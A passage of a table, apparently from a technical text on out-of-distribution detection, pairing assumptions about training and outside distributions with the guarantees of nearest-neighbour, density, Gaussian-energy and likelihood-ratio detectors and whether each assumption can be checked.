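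| A gap wider than τ between the supports, and a bounded support for P | With enough data, a nearest-neighbour detector accepts no outside inputs and rejects few legitimate ones. | Partly. One can measure the distance to sample outliers but not to future ones. |
| Disjoint supports and a smooth density of P with known constants | With enough data, a threshold on a local density estimate makes few errors. | No. Finite data can't rule out sharp changes in the density between the training inputs. |
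| Separated Gaussians with the same covariance | The Gaussian energy score ranks inputs by density, and its mean value before taking logarithms goes to zero under Q as the separation grows. The bound does not guarantee a particular AUROC. | Partly. Tests on training features can reveal classes that are not Gaussian, but checking Q requires outside examples. |
| A known Q, with P also known | The ratio p/q has the highest possible AUROC and catches the most outside inputs at any allowed false-alarm rate. | Only for outside inputs already collected. Future ones may come from another distribution. |
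| A finite family of known Qs, with P also known | Separate tests limit the total false-alarm rate and give a guaranteed detection rate for each listed Q. | Partly. One can compare collected outside inputs with the list but can't show that the list is complete. |
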